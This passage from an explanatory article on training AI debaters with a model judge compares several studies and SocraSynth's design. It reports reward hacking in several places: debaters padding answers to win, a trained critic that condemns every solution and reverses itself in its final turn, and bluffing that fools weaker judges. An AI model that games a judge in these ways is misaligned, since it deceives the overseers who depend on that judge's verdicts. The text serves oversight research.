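The critic helped only when its turns were short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the judge favoured length, so Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. They solved this by telling the debaters to keep critiques and rebuttals within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reducing their reward in proportion to any excess. Alice's original solution had no word limit.

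This is a problem for SocraSynth's idea of asking for deeper counterarguments, because a more developed argument is usually longer. A debater that might otherwise pad its answer once learns through training to pad every answer.

The limits could also leave the judge unaware of a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues warn that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. In their experiments, however, the runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar peak accuracy on these problems, though there was only one run at each length. Checking whether a study supports a claim about library fines might well take more words than pointing out a mistake in algebra.

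A debater can examine a point in depth and still write a short turn. Bob could reason privately for as long as he liked before writing his short critique. A directive could likewise have a debater check a point more thoroughly and then report only the most important finding. If that isn't enough, another short exchange would at least let the opponent reply, which a single long turn does not.

A word limit doesn't remove the judge's other biases. Under a 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive and used more bold type. Khan and colleagues had also limited each debater's turn to 150 words to counter the judge's preference for long answers, so that preference was a problem before training with current models.

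### When the critic fools the judge

Wells and colleagues trained both debaters on difficult competition problems from the MATH dataset. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In one version, the critic spoke once after the proposer, and in another, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke last.

With this judge, debate training raised the proposer's accuracy more than training without a critic did, but less than training on known answers did. In the longer version, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in strong language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first turn, then called the solution incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

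The proposer could keep improving while its judge got worse because training only requires the judge to accept correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose 60% of the proposer's solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Only half of the judge's verdicts are right, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to earn a reward. A judge that accepted 90% of both kinds would be right 58% of the time, but its rewards would not favor correct solutions.

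These results come from one random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the version without a critic. They also didn't test an untrained critic for comparison, so the benefit may not depend on training both sides.

Whether a dishonest critic matters depends on the purpose of the debate. Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first turn when they use the trained model, so they can accept a Bob who lies if he makes Alice more accurate. SocraSynth, however, is meant to give people a useful exchange of arguments. If a system had trained B to make false accusations to improve A's case for dropping fines, it would have ruined B's side of the debate, which was half of what the library asked for.

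### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect whether a critic helps:

| | Arcadia Alignment | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the score | Best-of-N | Training | Training | Measurement only |
| Main debaters | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 |
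| Main judge | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | A weaker model from the same family |
| Tasks | Programming, puzzles, Lean proofs | Harder competition maths | MATH | Programming, puzzles |
| Critic's role | Must attack | Rewarded for winning | Rewarded for winning | Free to agree |

Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference from Wells and colleagues' results to the task. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, so it had less to learn about mathematics. Kenton and colleagues think this ability is also why Wells and colleagues limited the model to writing 768 tokens at a time. That limit is several times longer than Bob's 150 words, so the critic had more room to overwhelm the judge.

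The judge's strength probably matters at least as much. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, Bob began to bluff and the judge often believed him, much as in the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Bob also spoke last in their main experiment, so having the last word can't be the whole explanation. When Wells and colleagues used a stronger judge, the same problem developed more slowly and was less severe.

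The untrained critics that Elasky and colleagues tested helped only when they knew more than the judge and the judge checked their claims. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points after the judge read the debate. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic knew barely more than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. With gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

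An update, *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and finds a benefit in five of eight pairings. In one of the successful pairings on programming problems, the judge's recall (how reliably it recognises solutions of a given kind) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which may account for some of the drop, but the researchers conclude that much of the judge's success probably comes from accepting whatever the critic says.

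A commenter on the update objected to its measure of accuracy, macro-F1. This averages the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions, and it can give a higher score to a judge that accepts and rejects in more equal numbers, even if the judge is guessing. The researchers recalculated the results as plain accuracy, and the benefit was smaller but still clear. The gain on programming problems fell from 14 points to 7.6 for the strongest pairing, and the gains on puzzles fell from 14 and 16 points to about 11 each.

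A judge that follows its critic does well as long as the critic is knowledgeable and trying to be right. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree with the proposer and never trained them to win. A critic trained to make the judge reject every solution is no longer trying to be right, which removes the reason for trusting it. A check done before training can give a misleadingly good result, so anyone training debaters would need to repeat it as training continues.

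It is still unclear how much training the critic helps. Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from optimising the critic, while Kenton and colleagues report that critics not trained alongside Alice were no better than no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that best-of-N cannot teach the proposer anything across questions, so an unchanging critic stays useful. In reinforcement learning, Alice can discover over thousands of debates what an unchanging critic misses.

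Training critics to persuade the judge of the truth may also be hard. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, but he improved slowly. When they rewarded him for classifying solutions correctly himself, he learned this reasonably well, so his main difficulty was convincing the judge.

### Rewarding each exchange

These experiments with training and trees of debates all use tasks with answers that a program can check. They cannot show whether a judge's score would stay reliable when debates are optimized to raise it on a question about library fines, where a persuasive mistake is harder to expose. For such questions, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger held-out judge in place of known answers, although it may share some of the weaker judge's biases.

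The rewards also differ from the running scores that SocraSynth would use, because the reward for every turn comes from the judge's verdict on the whole debate. Kenton and colleagues have a way to train individual turns without scoring each exchange. They hold the earlier turns fixed, generate several versions of one turn, run each version of the debate to the end, and compare the final rewards.

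Someone could use running scores as rewards instead, but the calculation would matter. Suppose debater A gets running scores of 7, 7 and 5 in one debate and 4, 6 and 8 in another. Adding them up gives 19 and 18, so training would favour the debate in which A's case fell apart. If the reward for each exchange is the change in score, starting from 5, the totals are 0 and 3. The intermediate scores cancel out:

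(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) = s₃ − s₀

This works only if the algorithm credits each turn with all later changes in the judge's score, as well as the immediate one. If it credits only the immediate change, a debater can gain from a claim that looks convincing until the opponent answers it. In the earlier holiday debate, Alice would keep her reward for saying that the passport would arrive too late, even after Bob pointed out the expedited service.
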